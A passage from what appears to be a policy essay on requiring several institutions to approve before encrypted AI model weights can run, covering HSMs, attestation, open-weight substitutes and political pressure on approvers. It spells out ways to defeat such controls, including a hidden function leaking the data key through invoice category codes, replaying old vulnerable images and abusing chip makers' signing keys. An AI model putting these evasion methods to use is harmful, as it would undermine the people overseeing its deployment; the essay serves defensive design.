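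1. Before training starts, the five institutions set up the HSM and its 3-of-5 rule. The HSM then creates the wrapping key as a public-key pair. Anyone can encrypt with the public half, but decrypting requires the private half, which stays in the HSM.
2. The institutions review a training image that contains the HSM's public key.
3. The image starts on attested machines, creates the data key itself and trains the model in protected memory.
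4. It encrypts every checkpoint and the finished weights with the data key, and encrypts the data key with the HSM's public key. Nothing else leaves the protected memory except routine progress figures.
5. It signs a statement giving the hash of the finished weights, then erases the data key.

Like the approvers' keys in design C, the HSM's public key has to be part of the measured image, or the company could substitute its own key and recover the data key later. Restarting from an encrypted checkpoint after a crash would also take three approvals each time. To avoid this, the institutions could let the HSM release a separate checkpoint key automatically, but only to the training image and only if that image can do nothing except train.

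The biggest obstacle is scale. Even Vera Rubin protects only 72 GPUs together, and training a leading model takes thousands, so the image would have to check the attestation of hundreds of servers and encrypt the traffic between them. Protecting only the last stage of training would be cheaper, but the nearly finished model from the stage before would remain readable, and an operator could finish it for far less than it cost to train.

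Researchers also need access after training. At the third of its five security levels, RAND would let up to 50 people work directly with readable weights on an isolated network. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. At RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour, copying 400 GB would take about 114 years. The limit protects the weights only if the software has already erased the data key, which is much smaller and could be copied out quickly.

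A stolen copy of the encrypted file can remain a risk even after the institutions retire the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the ciphertext until a way to decrypt it appears, such as a later break-in at the key system. The institutions should therefore destroy the wrapping key once nobody needs the model.

### Other models that need no approval

The operator could also leave the protected model encrypted and load an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto the same eight GPUs. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch measures this on an index that combines many tests, where the average gap was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

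Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for older open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but found it "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

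A model that is months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people who download an open model can also remove its guardrails.

If the four-month average holds, a model that leads the field in January will have a free equivalent by about May. A quorum requirement can therefore delay access to a given level of capability, but it has to be applied to each new leading model to keep doing so. The delay could be longer for a model that its developer never releases, since these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test.

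How much downloadable models weaken the approval requirement depends on the danger. The coup scenarios of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar depend partly on a small group having capabilities that nobody else has. A downloadable model doesn't give the group that advantage, because the opposition, the courts and the newspapers can use it too. But it might still do the work of soldiers and civil servants who would have refused to help, and nobody could withhold it from the group.

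A customer can also avoid an approval requirement by changing suppliers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. The government then penalised the company. Judge Rita Lin ruled the penalties illegal in August but wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. If Claude had required three approvals and competing models none, the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor.

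A law could require a quorum for every model above some capability level, which would deal with rival suppliers but not with weights that are already public.

Even approved use can help create a substitute for a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Das (2026) proposes controls on the release of a model's internal data but concedes that they can't stop someone from training on ordinary answers they are allowed to collect. A copy trained on the invoice-sorting model's answers would learn little besides sorting invoices. But a general assistant used by thousands of staff could produce millions of useful examples, so its mandate should limit the number of requests.

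### Trusting the approved image

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, its reference design doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model's owner or a flaw in the inference code. Either could defeat the approval requirement while the attestation remained valid.

Suppose a programmer at the company is working with the operator and adds a hidden function to the invoice-sorting image. The software accepts only forty category codes as answers, but each answer can still carry about 5.3 bits of information. The image could therefore encode the 256-bit data key in its answers to 49 invoices, or about eleven minutes of normal traffic. Staff would see some misfiled invoices. The operator would read the codes, rebuild the key and decrypt their copy of the weights.

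An accidental bug in the image can be just as useful to the operator. The image has to read files and network messages that pass through the operator's machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the code that reads them has a bug, a specially crafted message could let the attacker run their own code inside the protected environment. The image contains no secrets, so the operator can practise the attack on a copy for months.

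Much of the code also comes from outsiders. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it depends on so many other packages, and lists a December 2022 compromise of one of PyTorch's dependencies among past incidents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the necessary libraries.

Reproducible builds reveal when one party has secretly added something to its image, but not when every party's image has the same flaw. If technicians at all five institutions download the same tampered compiler, they will produce identical bad images. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which tools for building protected software were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The institutions should obtain their tools separately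 and check that they match the published versions.

The technicians also can't read the source code of some of NVIDIA's software, so they can confirm that they all have the same file but not what it does. NVIDIA argues that companies working together don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, but accepts that high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. The example is such a deployment, and the institutions could make access for their auditors a condition of buying the GPUs. A single ministry probably couldn't get those terms, but a group of governments might.

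Reviewers also need time. RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the code that handles the weights, so that several people have a chance to object. For five institutions with their own technicians, a week would be more realistic, with a faster procedure for urgent security fixes.

Old images remain dangerous after a fix. If reviewers find a flaw in version 12 and approve version 13, the operator can still request a start with version 12, and a busy approver may not notice the old version number. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a similar attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The verifiers have to remove version 12 from their lists as soon as somebody finds the flaw, and any server already running it should get no further lease.

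### Powers above the quorum

The quorum controls only the release of the data key. Other people control the software, the list of acceptable measurements and the HSM's settings, and could use those powers to make the quorum's decision irrelevant. NVIDIA's threat model has a table of the parties in its design and what each controls. The last column of the table below applies those powers to the example.

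| Party | What it controls in NVIDIA's design | What it could do to a 3-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The image's contents, the encryption of the weights, the key-release policy | Hide a leak in the image, keep the data key or write a policy without a quorum |
| Confidential-computing software provider | The attestation client and the tools that measure the image | Give the approvers the wrong fingerprint to approve |
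| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy, HSM configuration | Accept an altered image or remove the quorum |
| Platform operator | The server, its firmware, its network and the launch of the virtual machine | Refuse to run the model |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, logging and retention | Admit users the approvers didn't expect |

NVIDIA's separation of powers works well against the operator, who doesn't get the weights or the keys. By default, the key-release authority doesn't administer the server. But that authority has four of the powers that matter most to a quorum, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover.

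The five institutions can split those powers by requiring four approvals for any change to the policies, the reference values or the HSM's settings. They should also be present when the HSM is set up and have it create the wrapping key only after the four-approval rule is in force. Otherwise, whoever installed the device might have copied the key beforehand.

The table leaves out the chip makers, though the whole scheme depends on their signing keys. Someone with NVIDIA's keys could certify an imitation GPU. They could also sign firmware that copies the weights, and a new list of fingerprints that makes that firmware look acceptable. Intel or AMD could do the same for the CPU. The HSM's maker could sign an update that makes the HSM ignore the quorum, though someone would still have to install it.

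A list of permitted machines helps against an imitation GPU if it records each chip's public key. Serial numbers wouldn't be enough, because NVIDIA could issue a new certificate with an old serial number. The institutions can guard against malicious firmware by keeping their own list of accepted firmware fingerprints instead of downloading NVIDIA's each time. Each new firmware version would then need four approvals, which would delay urgent fixes.

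None of this helps if a maker hides a weakness in the chip. Buying the CPU and GPU from different makers doesn't solve the problem, because a weakness in either is enough to defeat the protection. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could put pressure on all three. Rival countries sharing a model would have to accept that risk or wait for chips from makers they trust more.

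### Five approvers under one superior

The HSM can't detect that several approvers take orders from the same person. If the company, the audit office and the ministry all depend on the president, one order from the president is enough to start the model.

A leader can also replace approvers. For example, the president could dismiss the approvers from the audit office and the ministry and appoint loyal successors. If the signing keys pass to whoever holds the office, the president gains two votes immediately. If each key belongs to a person, the successors must register new keys, which takes four approvals. Personal keys therefore look safer, although a dismissed official would keep a vote until the other approvers registered a replacement.

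An approver may also be pressured without losing their job. After Anthropic refused the two military uses, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the label threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other defence suppliers. Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk.

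Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a similar supply chain risk label under a different rule (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dispute was over a contract and did not involve a quorum. Still, a company that sells to the government is a doubtful choice to independently approve the government's use of AI.

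RAND recommends that AI companies vet investors and others in positions of influence, and provide personal protection at the highest security level for people who handle sensitive material. It also recommends that staff know how to report suspected illegitimate access to an outside body, such as the FBI, when a senior official is involved. These measures would help the approvers too. But in the example, the police who protect the approvers may answer to the person threatening them.

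The approvers would be harder to control if different bodies appointed them and they had fixed terms and independent budgets. One or two could work under another country's law, which would protect them best, but an army would probably not accept that.

Hiding the votes might also help, because it is harder to punish a refusal if nobody knows who refused. Some threshold signatures show that three of five people signed without revealing which three. But the public record would then also hide who approved a harmful request, so the institutions would have to choose between protecting refusers and holding approvers responsible.

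### What happens after approval

Neither releasing the data key nor attestation limits what the operator then asks the model to do. Das points out that a good attestation result shows that the environment is in the expected state, not that a particular later output is authorised.

Existing customers can also keep using a model after a dispute with its supplier. In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support bombing in Iran. That work may not have included either of the uses Anthropic had refused. MeriTalk reports that, according to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, and so no hidden way to stop them. With a lease, the Pentagon's permission to run Claude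 would have ended when the lease expired.

Leases and mandates limit the use of the model, but not the use of what it has already produced. During a one-day lease, the operator could have the model write a program that ranks citizens by their political views. That program could then run on ordinary computers for years, and the approvers would have no control over it.

Signed receipts would at least help the approvers find out how the model was used. One proposal that Das reviews would produce a numbered receipt for each answer, linking the model's identity to hashes of the input and output. If the audit office had receipts 1 to 41,200 and 41,301 to 200,000 for November, it would know that 100 were missing. To check the rest, it would also need the texts, because a hash doesn't reveal what the operator asked.

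Das objects that a missing receipt doesn't stop the answer from going out. His own design releases a piece of sensitive information only after a check confirms that this particular release is allowed. The design is an unfinished draft by one inventor and doesn't restrict ordinary answers. The example's software could still withhold each answer until the audit office confirmed that it had received the full text. A fault at the audit office would then stop the ministry's payments, so confirming batches of a thousand would be more practical.

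### Switching off a model that others need

The approvers can't make the operator run the model. NVIDIA says its design doesn't defend against denial of service, since the operator can always cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. Suppose the ministry runs the server on which the parliamentary committee uses the model to check government spending. In the week of a budget inquiry, the ministry could report a fault and leave the server off, even if all five approvers had signed.

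The remedy is a second server under a different operator, for example at the audit office, with its own copy of the encrypted weights. The same HSM rule would apply, so the audit office couldn't use the model alone either. The institutions would have to buy eight more GPUs and guard another room, and another group would have physical access to a machine that handles the data key.

The operator worries instead that the approvers will withhold a model it depends on. In the Washington case, the majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat. An army that won't accept that risk from a supplier is unlikely to give a veto to a court and a parliamentary committee. It might accept a 30-day lease that the approvers could refuse to renew but couldn't cut short, because that would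 give it up to a month to find a replacement.
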